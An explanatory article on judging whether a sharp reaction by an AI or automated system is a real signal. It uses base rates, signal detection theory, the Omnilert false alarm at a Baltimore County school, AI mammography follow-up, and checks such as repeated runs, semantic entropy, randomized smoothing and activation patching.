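| | Real change | No real change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System reacts | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| System does not react | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
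| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 109 reactions, or about 8%, are real. The general formula is

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{reaction}) = \frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)},$$

where h is the share of real changes that the system catches (0.9), f is the share of other readings that set it off (0.01), and b is the base rate, the share of all readings that contain a real change (0.001).

The system reacts to 90% of real changes, and people easily mistake that figure for the share of its reactions that are real. Overall accuracy doesn't help, because the system classifies about 99% of readings correctly, while one that never reacted would classify about 99.9% correctly. A developer might also test the system on 5,000 readings with a real change and 5,000 without. It would react correctly 4,500 times and falsely 50 times, so about 99% of its reactions would be real. The developer and the operator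 would then have very different impressions of the same system, both based on correct data.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of the real reactions and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones. About 8 real and 10 false reactions remain, so nearly half of those left are real. A retrained copy of the same model would probably remove far fewer false reactions.

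Large camera networks have the same problem. The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert software to search images from 9,500 cameras for guns, according to a report by the state's inspector general for education cited in The Baltimore Banner. A lawyer for students suing the district claims in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the system produces 12 false positives a day. If he is right, each camera causes a false alarm only about once every two years on average, but staff have to deal with one every two hours. According to the inspector general, staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required them to contact the police.

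### The ability to discriminate and the readiness to say "real"

A system may raise many false alarms because it reacts to weak evidence, not because it is bad at telling real changes from harmless ones. Signal detection theory separates how well a system can tell them apart from how much evidence it needs before it reacts.

The theory assumes that each input produces some evidence of a real change. Real changes produce more on average, but noise makes the amounts overlap, so some harmless inputs produce more evidence than some real changes. In the standard version, the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless inputs and one for real changes. The system or person classifies an input as a real change whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

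The distance between the centres of the curves measures the ability to discriminate:

$$d' = z(h) - z(f).$$

Here, z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from its centre. The system in the example has z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.01) = −2.33, so d′ is about 3.6. Moving the threshold changes the readiness to say "real" but leaves d′ the same:

| Threshold | Real changes caught | False alarms on other readings | Reactions per 10,000 readings | Share of reactions that are real |
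|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.1% | 17 | 41% |
| Original | 90% | 1% | 109 | 8% |
| Lenient | 99% | 10% | 1,009 | 1% |

An operator who finds only 10 real changes among 1,009 reactions may conclude that the system can hardly distinguish real changes from errors. With the strict threshold, the same operator might call it fairly reliable, although it now misses three real changes in ten. Estimating d′ requires knowing how many real changes the system missed, and a list of its alarms doesn't include them.

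The theory also clarifies the results of Veerabadran and colleagues. When people are asked what an altered picture of an omelette shows, they answer "omelette", which might mean that they detect nothing of the cat pattern or that they detect too little to change their answer. Requiring participants to pick one of two pictures removes most of the influence of readiness. For such choices, d′ is √2 times z of the proportion correct. People's 52% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.07, so they do detect the pattern, but only barely. The network's 85.3% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5.

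The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the original example there are about 11 false reactions for every real one, so acting on all of them makes sense only if missing a real change is at least 11 times as bad as acting on a false alarm. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that its system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". This is a sensible argument for a lenient threshold when a false alarm takes a reviewer a minute to check, but it doesn't justify sending armed police on equally weak evidence.

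### Trust drifts with experience

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves. People may accept a wrong answer they would have rejected without the system, or may stop looking for problems because it has not reported any. Alarm fatigue leads people to give the output too little weight. After many false alarms, they respond more slowly, check less carefully or stop responding.

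When real events are rare, people easily learn to dismiss alerts and to trust the system when it doesn't react. Suppose that 1% of alerts are real. A reviewer who has handled 100 of them has a 37% chance of never having seen a real one. Such a reviewer would have been right every time by dismissing alerts without looking, so nothing in their experience gives them a reason to keep looking carefully. The lack of a reaction is even easier to trust. In the example of the 10,000 readings, someone who double-checked the 9,891 that caused no reaction would find only one missed change, and would probably give up long before checking them all.

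A system may also fail to raise an alert for reasons unrelated to the danger. In January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed a fellow student, wounded another and then killed himself. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the school's Omnilert system was running but did not detect the gun because no camera using the software had it in view. Anyone who took the lack of an alert as evidence of safety would have been wrong. Undark also found little to no evidence that such systems have prevented shootings, although this is hard to establish for such rare events.

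As people become familiar with a system, they can get better at predicting its answers without getting better at judging whether those answers are right. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with coloured static, participants matched the network's choices more often in later trials than in earlier ones, apparently because they had become better at working out which patch of static it called a robin. None of the patches was a photograph of a robin, so participants had learned to anticipate the network's mistakes. That could help someone who already knows the answers are mistakes, but not someone who has to find out whether a particular answer is wrong.

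Showing people the evidence behind an alert may not protect against misplaced trust. In Baltimore County, people who received the same alert acted on it in opposite ways.

### The snack bag at Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He was holding a bag of Doritos, and the Omnilert system flagged it as a possible gun. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

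| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The system issues an alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

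Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, according to the students' lawsuit as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The officers found no gun.

The reviewers had recognised the false alarm within two minutes, but their decision did not reach the people who acted on the alert. Under the district's procedure, only the central safety office decides whether to call the police, but other staff receive alerts and cancellations for information. Fifteen people received this alert. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police,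 who had by then cleared the school grounds.

The lawsuit, filed in November 2026, alleges that she overrode the cancellation, while the district says she did not know about it. The courts have not yet decided. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the search, but the district, Omnilert and the lawsuit all put it within about two minutes of the alert.

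The principal may have been readier than the reviewers to call the alert real. The evidence fits that explanation at least as well as automation bias, or misplaced trust in the software. The reviewers had the same label and rejected it, and a principal who is unsure may reasonably think that a wrong call to the police is better than a shooting. The label may still have had an effect, because it gave the principal a reason to look for a gun, and the experiments with adversarial images suggest that a label makes a resemblance easier to see.

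The lawsuit also alleges that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating and that Omnilert's monitoring team approved it before it reached the school. Most people would probably take that rating to mean a 90% chance of a gun. But fewer than 1% of all alerts required a call to the police, so that reading would be badly wrong unless highly rated alerts were far more reliable than the rest.

It is also unclear what the software reacted to. A company spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general concluded that the cause was the position and angle of Allen's hand, not the bag. Both explanations sound plausible to someone looking at the picture. To decide between them, someone would have to change the bag and the hand separately and run the software on each version.

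The district's superintendent said the program had worked as intended by sending an alert for people to check. This is a defense of the lenient threshold, but the alert was still a false alarm because there was no gun. The inspector general also found no racial bias in the software. Allen is Black, and his grandfather doubts this finding and asks whether the principal would have alerted the police if the students had been white. Examining the software can't answer that question, because it concerns the principal's readiness to act.

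### The truth may arrive late or never

At Kenwood, the alert was found to be wrong within about half an hour because police searched the students and found a bag of chips. After most cancelled alerts, nobody is searched. If reviewers cancelled an alert about a real gun that its owner never fired, the district would probably never find out. Reviewers are therefore more likely to learn that they wrongly confirmed an alert than that they wrongly cancelled one.

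In medicine, it may take years to learn whether an AI system's warning was a fault or a real signal. When radiologists see nothing suspicious on a woman's screening mammogram (a breast X-ray), she goes home without a biopsy, the test that could show whether she has cancer. If an AI system flags the same scan, nobody can tell that day whether the system or the radiologists are right.

Researchers can study such disagreements by running the system on stored scans that radiologists read as normal, then checking which of the women later developed cancer. Suppose the system flags 500 of 10,000 such scans. Within two years of the scans, doctors had diagnosed cancer in 15 of the 500 flagged women and in 35 of the other 9,500.

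| | Women | Later cancers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 15 | 3.0% |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 35 | 0.4% |

On the day of the scan, all 500 flags looked like false alarms. Within two years, cancer was about eight times as common among the flagged women as among the others, so the flags contained information that the radiologists missed or did not act on. But 97% of the flagged women still had no diagnosis, and 35 of the 50 cancers appeared in women the system had not flagged.

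A later cancer also doesn't prove that the flag was a correct detection. The tumour may have been visible on the original scan, or it may have started growing afterwards, with the system reacting to something that makes cancer more likely, such as dense breast tissue. Some flags will be followed by cancer only by coincidence, since about 2 of the 500 women would have developed it even if the flags had been random. The difference matters because a biopsy helps only if there is already something to find.

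Radiologists can look at the old scan again to find out whether a tumour was visible. But if they know where the cancer later appeared, they may see signs that nobody could reasonably have noticed at the time, much as people see the bagel once they have read the label. A fairer test mixes these scans with scans of women who stayed healthy and doesn't tell the radiologists which are which.

Flags that still look false after two years may be correct. If a slow-growing tumour appears in the third year, a flag counted as a false alarm may have been an early warning, and the system's measured performance improves although neither the scan nor the output has changed. A longer wait also gives more time for new tumours unrelated to the flag to appear.

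The comparison becomes even harder once a hospital starts acting on the flags. Doctors examine flagged women more thoroughly and so find more cancers among them, including some that would never have caused symptoms. Cancers in the other women go undetected for longer. This makes the system appear to predict cancer better than it does. To measure its accuracy fairly, doctors would have to give some unflagged women the same additional examinations.

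## Which checks work without opening the model?

Someone who can't wait years to learn whether the system was right can test a sharp reaction now by running the system again, altering the input, or looking for evidence elsewhere. These checks need only inputs and outputs. It makes sense to repeat the run first, since that takes the least effort.

### Run the same input again

The first check is to measure how much the system's output varies between identical runs. If it varies as much as it did after the small input change, there may be no reaction to explain.

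An operator can check whether the tank alarm reacted to noise by reading the pressure gauge again. If ten readings within a minute range from 0.97 to 1.03, the step from 0.99 to 1.01 may be gauge noise. The operator learns nothing by feeding the stored reading of 1.01 into the alarm again, because the formula gives the same score every time.

With language models the output itself varies, so one answer before an edit and one after it prove little. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, turned the comparison into a hypothesis test. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give the revised procedure:

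1. Run the original prompt k times and the edited prompt k times.
2. Turn each answer into a vector with an embedding model, a network that places texts of similar meaning close together. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.
3. Collect the similarities between all pairs of answers to the original prompt. This is the noise floor.
4. Collect the similarities between each answer to the original prompt and each answer to the edited one.
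5. Measure how far apart the two collections are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
6. Shuffle all 2k answers, deal them into two groups at random, and repeat steps 3 to 5 many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the difference is at least as large as the real one.

Suppose a model recommends treatment in 9 of 10 runs of the original prompt and in 3 of 10 runs of the edited one. For simplicity, count two answers as similar if they make the same recommendation. Among answers to the original prompt, 80% of pairs agree, compared with 34% of pairs that take one answer from each prompt. If we randomly split the 20 answers into two groups of ten, about 1% of the splits give a difference this large, so chance is a poor explanation. Ten runs per prompt are enough here, but three would be too few, because six answers can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, and even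 complete disagreement between the prompts could not bring the p-value below 5%.

The 2024 paper describes shuffling the similarity scores. The 2025 version describes shuffling the answers instead, because each answer contributes to many scores, so the scores are not independent.

A significant result means the edit changed the distribution of answers. It doesn't show whether the change was right. With enough runs, even a trivial shift becomes significant, so the size of the difference matters too. A nonsignificant result means only that the test detected no shift in meaning. Rauba and colleagues report that changes are harder to detect in long prompts and that results depend on the embedding model. A tester who tries 20 edits should expect one false positive at the usual 5% threshold. The standard correction divides the threshold by the number of edits, so detecting an effect takes more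 runs.

In the 2024 experiments, Rauba and colleagues reworded questions without changing their meaning and counted how often the answers shifted significantly. The share was 5% for GPT-3.5, 15% for GPT-4 and 25% for Llama-3.1-8B. A test at the 5% level flags about 5% of edits that have no effect, so the GPT-3.5 figure is no higher than expected by chance. The GPT-4 figure has a standard deviation of 30 points, which makes the ranking of these older models doubtful.

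Training can have a noise floor as well. In *Analyzing Hypersensitive AI*, Regneri, Hoffmann and colleagues (2018) studied a German retailer's product recommendations. They trained five models on the same file, using 30 parallel processes that updated the same numbers without waiting for one another. On average, the models agreed on only 75% of a product's five nearest neighbours. Someone who deleted a customer's data between two such runs could have mistaken this noise for an effect of the deletion. The researchers removed the randomness, so that identical data gave identical models, and then left out one of 1.3 million browsing sessions. In 487 of 500 trials, this changed the internal codes that the training method assigned to products, and without the randomness they could attribute the change to the missing session.

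### Check whether the repeated answers agree in meaning

The same repeated runs also show how settled the model's answer is. Semantic entropy measures how far sampled answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. If p<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

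$$-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

The entropy of the sampled answers is zero when they all mean the same thing. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small model answered a multiple-choice question with D and gave that answer a probability close to 1. But five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for an entropy of 1.92 bits. This exceeded a preset threshold, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B.

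The usual measure of such a detector is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues measured 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for a version that treated every difference in wording as a difference in meaning. Semantic entropy can still group answers incorrectly, as when it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and flagged a correct answer.

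Semantic entropy targets arbitrary errors, which change from one run to the next. Farquhar and colleagues state that it does not help with errors a model makes consistently, and these now seem to be a large part of the problem. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on seven collections of tasks and found that standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62. Depending on the collection, all the sampled answers fell into a single group for 39% to 99% of the questions the models got wrong.

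Part of that failure comes from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, so two financial summaries that differ in one figure may end up in the same group. On the summaries, where the 99% occurred, a measure that used the degree of similarity directly scored 0.75 with GPT-5.4, while standard semantic entropy scored 0.49. The answers did differ in informative ways, but the grouping was too coarse to capture them. Measures based on word probabilities sometimes did even better, though no method was best everywhere and the samples were small.

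Other studies find errors that do repeat across samples. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.78 on base models, which have only learned to continue text, but 0.51 after they are trained to follow instructions. In 68.4% of the confident errors it examined in the instruction-trained models, new samples repeated the invented name or fact. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.58 and concluded that semantic entropy "detects uncertainty, not incorrectness".

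Step-by-step reasoning seems to make the remaining errors more uniform. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested Qwen3, a model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its weights. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers were the same. If four wrong answers are 8, 8, 8 and 5, three of the six possible pairs match, so the probability is 0.5. Switching reasoning on raised the average probability in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. It also made the model wrong less often, but when the model was wrong, its answers were less likely to disagree.

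The entropy of the system's answers across repeated runs is worth computing both before and after the input change. If the answers vary widely in both cases, the apparent jump may be two draws from the same mixture. If ten runs agree on one answer before the change and ten agree on another after it, the jump is stable, but a model with a consistent fault would give the same result.

### Make edits with known effects

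A stable jump should be compared with the system's responses to other edits. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer, while a directional test changes something that should affect it in a specified way. Both are needed because a system that never reacts would pass every invariance test.

Rauba and colleagues applied both to medical prompts. In one experiment, they told models to act in a certain role before answering a health question. They expected little change for a doctor, a nurse and two other medical roles, and a clear change for a comedian, a child, a robot and a conference reviewer. None of the medical roles significantly shifted GPT-4's or GPT-3.5's answers, while two of the other four shifted GPT-4's and three shifted GPT-3.5's. The researchers conclude that smaller models show no such pattern, but Llama-3.1-8B is a counterexample in their own results,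 since its answers shifted for none of the medical roles and three of the others. Gemma-2-9B's answers shifted for three of the medical roles and none of the others. Phi-3-mini's answers shifted for none of the eight. The roles may have had no effect, or its answers may have varied too much for the test to detect a shift.

Another experiment used patient descriptions and British guidelines on heart disease. Some edits, such as a new name, should not have changed the recommendation. Others, such as adding diabetes, moved the patient into a different risk level. Phi-3 was the best model if a user would accept at most 1% false reactions, and Mistral-7B was the best if the limit was 5%.

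The results of such tests put the original reaction in context:

| Harmless edits | Meaningful edits | What this suggests about the original reaction |
|---|---|---|
| answer stays | answer changes correctly | more credible, since the model is responding to relevant differences |
| answer changes | answer changes | weak evidence, since the model reacts to almost anything |
| answer stays | answer stays | unusual for this model, so worth tracing to a specific detail |
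| answer changes | answer stays | probably a response to the wrong features |

The edits should be about as large as the change that caused the reaction and stay close to the same input. A model whose output is stable when a name changes may still react sharply when a unit of measurement changes.

The main weakness is that the tester must already know which edits are harmless. One pair of prompts in the 2024 paper differs only in the patient's body mass index, which falls from 30 to 29. This small change could matter because 30 is a common cut-off for obesity, so the tester has to look up whether the guideline uses it. The tester also can't write an edit for a pattern they don't know about. In the invented X-ray example, the model could pass every test on age, position and brightness while relying on the faint grid from one hospital's scanner.

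### Take a vote over noisy copies

For images and sensor readings, a computer can generate thousands of small random changes. Randomized smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the input can then move without changing the result of the vote. If the noise has standard deviation s, the most common answer has probability p<sub>A</sub> and the runner-up has probability p<sub>B</sub>, the vote cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

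$$R = \frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion to a position on the bell curve, written as z in the previous section. Suppose s is 0.5, and 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph come out as "cat" and 10% as "dog". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If the vote is 60 to 40, R falls to 0.13.

The proof is based on the model for which a given move would be most harmful. With two classes, that model has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the move. For 90% of the copies to be on the "cat" side, the boundary must lie 1.28 standard deviations from the photograph, or 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. Any other model with the same 90% vote can withstand at least as large a move, so the proof requires no information about how the model works. Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so in practice people estimate them from a large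 sample and use a cautious lower bound for p<sub>A</sub>.

The guarantee applies to the vote, but the original model may still change its answer. Smoothing also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues built a smoothed classifier that was right on 67% of ordinary images and provably right on 49% under any change within a distance of 0.5. For changes within a distance of 3, the best figures were 44% and 12%. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or 100 pixels by a tenth of the brightness scale.

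The vote over noisy copies helps locate the cause of a jump. If the model answers "dog" for an altered photograph but "cat" for nearly all noisy copies of it, the "dog" answer holds only in a small region around that image. Many adversarial examples lie in such regions, but so do some real signals.

Suppose the tank is safe at most pressures but vibrates dangerously between 1.00 and 1.04, and the alarm is always right. At 1.02, it sounds. If we smooth the alarm with noise of standard deviation 0.1, only 16% of the noisy readings around 1.02 fall inside the dangerous band, so the vote is 84% for "safe" and the smoothed alarm stays silent. The formula gives a radius of 0.10, so the vote is provably "safe" from 0.92 to 1.12, which covers the whole dangerous band. In one dimension, smoothing erases any band narrower than about 1.35 standard deviations of the noise, because fewer than half of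 the noisy readings fall inside the band even when the true pressure is at its center.

Smoothing works better with a single threshold. If every pressure above 1.00 is dangerous, the smoothed alarm still switches at 1.00. But with noise of 0.1, the share of votes for "danger" rises only from 46% at 0.99 to 54% at 1.01, while the original score jumps from 0 to 1. Anyone who reads the share as a measure of risk would miss the sudden jump in risk at 1.00.

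*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) proved that smoothing shrinks bounded decision regions and can erase them. The effect also appeared in classifiers trained on noisy photographs. As the noise rose from 0.12 to 1.00, accuracy fell from 67% to 22% on cats and from 92% to 68% on the best-recognised class. Smoothing can erase an activity cliff in the same way, because if one molecule is potent and its close relatives are not, a vote among them will classify it as weak.

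### Look for independent evidence

Running the same model again cannot reveal an error that it always makes. Finding such an error takes evidence from outside the model, and the right kind of evidence depends on what is in doubt.

A second gauge helps rule out a fault in the first, as long as the two don't share a blocked pipe or a power supply. It can't show whether the alarm's threshold is right, because an accurate reading of 1.01 could come from either a failing seam or a sound one. A microphone that picks up cracking in the steel would give direct evidence of whether the seam is failing.

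Physical constraints can test a pressure reading without a second pressure gauge. In a sealed, rigid tank, the pressure of a gas is roughly proportional to its absolute temperature. A rise in pressure from 0.99 to 1.01 is about 2%, so at room temperature the gas should have warmed by about 6 °C. If a thermometer shows no warming and nobody has added gas, either the reading is wrong or the tank isn't sealed. This check can catch impossible results, but it misses the many wrong results that are physically possible.

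One check is to compare the model's output with that of a differently built model. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) found that single language models such as GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B often wrote programs that behaved identically and were all wrong. Pooling programs from several models substantially reduced this false agreement, because different models often make different mistakes. Comparing different models varies more than the retrained-copies test, which changes only the random starting weights. If a question has a single right answer, disagreement between models means at least one is wrong. But they could agree because of a shared error, since even models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text.

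### Ask whether the input resembles the training data

A model's test results come from inputs similar to its training data, so they are a poor guide to its performance on other kinds of input. A simple way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to measure the distance from the new input to its nearest neighbours in the training set. The threshold can be the distance that, say, 99% of ordinary inputs held back from training stay within, and a new input beyond it is unusual. For text and images, the distances can be computed with a separate embedding model, so there is no need to open the model under test.

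The check has to cover combinations of input values. If the tank alarm was trained on warm days at high pressure and cold days at low pressure, then a cold day at high pressure is unlike its training data, even though cold days and high pressure are each common in that data.

When an input is unfamiliar, the model's past accuracy is a poor guide, and so are the known error rates of the other checks. The reaction may still be correct, because real emergencies are rare and may be unfamiliar too. The model can also be wrong about inputs that look familiar. Adversarial examples stay very close to the ordinary images they start from, and the X-rays with the scanner's grid look familiar because the training set is full of them.

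### Combine the results

Few checks settle the matter alone, but their results can be multiplied together. The base-rate example left 9 real reactions for every 100 faults, which are odds of 9 to 100. Each check changes the odds as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{fault})}.$$

The reviewer in that example confirmed 90% of real reactions and 10% of faults. Passing such a check multiplies the odds that a reaction is real by 9, which raises the probability from 8% to 45% (odds of 81 to 100). Passing a second, independent check of the same quality raises it to 88% (729 to 100). Failing the first check divides the original odds by 9, which lowers the probability from 8% to 1%.

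The two checks are independent if a fault that passes the first is no more likely than any other to pass the second. Suppose they aren't, and 8 of the 10 faults that passed the first check also pass the second because neither check can detect the scanner's grid.

| | Real reactions left | Faults left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| After the first check | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
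| After a second, independent check | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |
| After a second check with the same weakness | 7.3 | 8 | 48% |

Used alone, the second check is as good as the first, whether or not the two share a weakness. If they do share one, adding the second check raises the probability that the reaction is a real signal by only 3 points, from 45% to 48%. Someone who multiplied the odds by 9 again would wrongly put it at 88%.

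In the noise-floor test, a p-value of 0.01 means that shuffling would produce such a difference 1% of the time. It is not one of these factors, and it does not mean that the reaction is 99% likely to be real, because a stable fault also passes the test. If 95% of real reactions and 60% of faults pass, a pass raises the probability that the reaction is real from 8% to only about 12%, while a failure lowers it to about 1%. Repeating the run is therefore much more useful for dismissing a reaction than for confirming one.

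The pass rates must come from past cases where someone established the truth. Estimating the overlap between two checks requires faults that passed the first, and few may be on record. When the overlap is unknown, a second check that works in a different way is safer, even if it is less accurate. In the X-ray example, suppose doctors take a new image on another scanner, and 80% of real reactions and 20% of faults pass this check, whether or not the grid caused the faults. The two checks together would leave about 6.5 real reactions and 2 faults, so 76% of the remaining reactions would be real.

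## What can be learned by looking inside the model?

Checks on outputs can show that a reaction is stable and that the model does not react to everything, but they don't show how the input change causes the reaction. Someone with access to the model's weights can also trace the change through the network to find out whether it affects the output through something relevant to the answer, such as a shadow on a lung, or through an irrelevant cue, such as a scanner's grid.

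### Patching one run into another

A language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every word of a text at every layer. To study a minimal pair, we can run the model on both texts and compare the hidden states word by word and layer by layer. In most current language models, information flows only from earlier words to later ones, so the hidden states are identical up to the word that differs and diverge from there.

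This comparison shows where the runs differ, but not which differences affect the output. The model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". Its hidden states may also reflect that the Colosseum is much older, which probably has no effect on the choice of city.

Activation patching tests which differences affect the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the two landmarks as an example. In one version of the procedure, a researcher takes these steps:

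1. Run the original text, "The Colosseum is in", and save its hidden states.
2. Run the altered text, "The Louvre is in", and record the output.
3. Run the altered text again, but replace one of its hidden states with the saved one from the original run.
4. Measure how much of the difference in output disappears.
5. Repeat for other words and layers.

The usual measure starts with D, the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change that the patch causes by the whole difference between the two runs:

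$$\text{normalised recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{altered}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original output. Suppose D is 4 in the original run and −6 in the altered run, a difference of 10.

| Hidden state copied from the original run | D after patching | Normalised recovery |
|---|---|---|
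| Landmark's name, layer 5 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Landmark's name, layer 25 | −5 | 0.10 |
| Last word, layer 5 | −6 | 0.00 |
| Last word, layer 25 | 3.5 | 0.95 |

In this invented case, the information that determines whether the model answers "Rome" or "Paris" is at the landmark's name in layer 5 and has moved to the last word by layer 25. The recoveries add up to more than 1 because the same information passes through both places. A single recovery can also exceed 1 or fall below 0 (*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, 2024). If the patch raised D to 6, the recovery would be 1.2, and the model would favour "Rome" more strongly than it did originally.

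Scores are more informative here than probabilities, because the same change in D can change the probability a lot or very little. If only two answers are possible, raising D from −1 to 1 lifts the probability of "Rome" from 27% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 6 lifts it only from 98.2% to 99.8%. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count characters, uses score differences for patching for a similar reason.

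Counting only whether the answer flips is even cruder because, as with the pressure alarm, a flip depends on how close the score already was to the threshold. Suppose five parts of a network each add 2 to D when patched. If the altered run starts at −9, patching any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so all five seem unimportant. If it starts at −1, patching any one flips the answer, so each seems to be the whole explanation.

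### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Patching can be done in either direction. Copying a hidden state from the original run into the altered one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the original answer, while copying from the altered run into the original tests whether the original state is necessary to keep that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can give different results.

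They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by combining information from both words. If the altered text has random words in both places, restoring the information about "Nobel" doesn't bring back the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. Yet removing either word's information from the original run breaks the answer. The results are reversed in a network where either of two parts can produce the answer alone.

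| | The answer needs both parts | Either part is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Restore one part in the altered run | no effect | restores the answer |
| Replace one part in the original run | breaks the answer | no effect |

A researcher who tries only one direction could therefore overlook a part that matters. Minimal pairs reduce the risk in the first column. If only the word "Nobel" changed, the information about "Peace" is already in place, so restoring the information about "Nobel" is enough.

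Researchers usually begin by patching whole hidden states and then move to smaller parts, such as attention heads. These are parts of a layer that copy information from one word's position to another's, so a changed detail often reaches the answer through them. For language models, Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing a word with a similar one instead of adding random noise to the text's vectors. The two methods identified different attention heads in the same network, and the noise may have disrupted how the network normally works.

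### A relevant fact or an irrelevant cue?

A high recovery identifies a place in the model that carries the difference between two inputs, but if the inputs differ in several ways, it does not show which difference matters. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest comparing pairs of inputs that differ in only one property. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre helps locate where the model handles the landmark, and translating the prompt into Italian helps locate where it handles the language. Asking for the country instead of the city helps locate the part that determines which fact the model recalls.

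Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which a model used a relevant fact to reach its answer. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, and found internal activity representing Texas before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a reply to the question, changing the state inside the network should not have produced the matching capital. The answer would therefore also change sharply if a user replaced Dallas with a Californian city, and the change would be justified because the new city is in a different state.

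The same reasoning could expose an irrelevant cue in the X-ray example. Suppose a patient has one X-ray on an old scanner and another on a new one a week later, and the predicted risk of pneumonia jumps from 15% to 60%. The second image contains a slightly darker patch on one lung and the invisible grid. Adding only the patch or only the grid to the first image would show which one raised the prediction, but people can't test the grid if they don't know it's there.

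The hospital has records of which scanner took each image. It could use them to train a probe to recognise the scanner. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's hidden states. Researchers could then run the model on the second X-ray and replace only the part of its hidden states that the probe reads with the value from the first X-ray. If the predicted risk falls back to nearly 15%, the jump depended on the scanner. If it stays near 60%, something else in the image probably caused it.

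This would work without anyone seeing the grid, but someone would have to suspect the scanner. It also relies on outside knowledge, because nothing in the network shows that the type of scanner doesn't affect whether a patient has pneumonia.

### Physics problems with details that cannot matter

To test whether a model's internals show that it relies on an irrelevant cue, researchers need cases where they are certain the cue is irrelevant. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) presents DECOY, a collection of such cases made up of 155 families of physics problems. Each family contains four versions of a problem that differ in one detail.

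In one family of problems, an object with a mass of 2.0 kg moves at 6.0 m/s, and the laboratory floor has an area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². The task is to find the object's kinetic energy, ½mv², which is 36 J whatever the floor's area. For problems like this one, a computer algebra program solved the formula for the answer and confirmed that the varied quantity did not appear in the solution.

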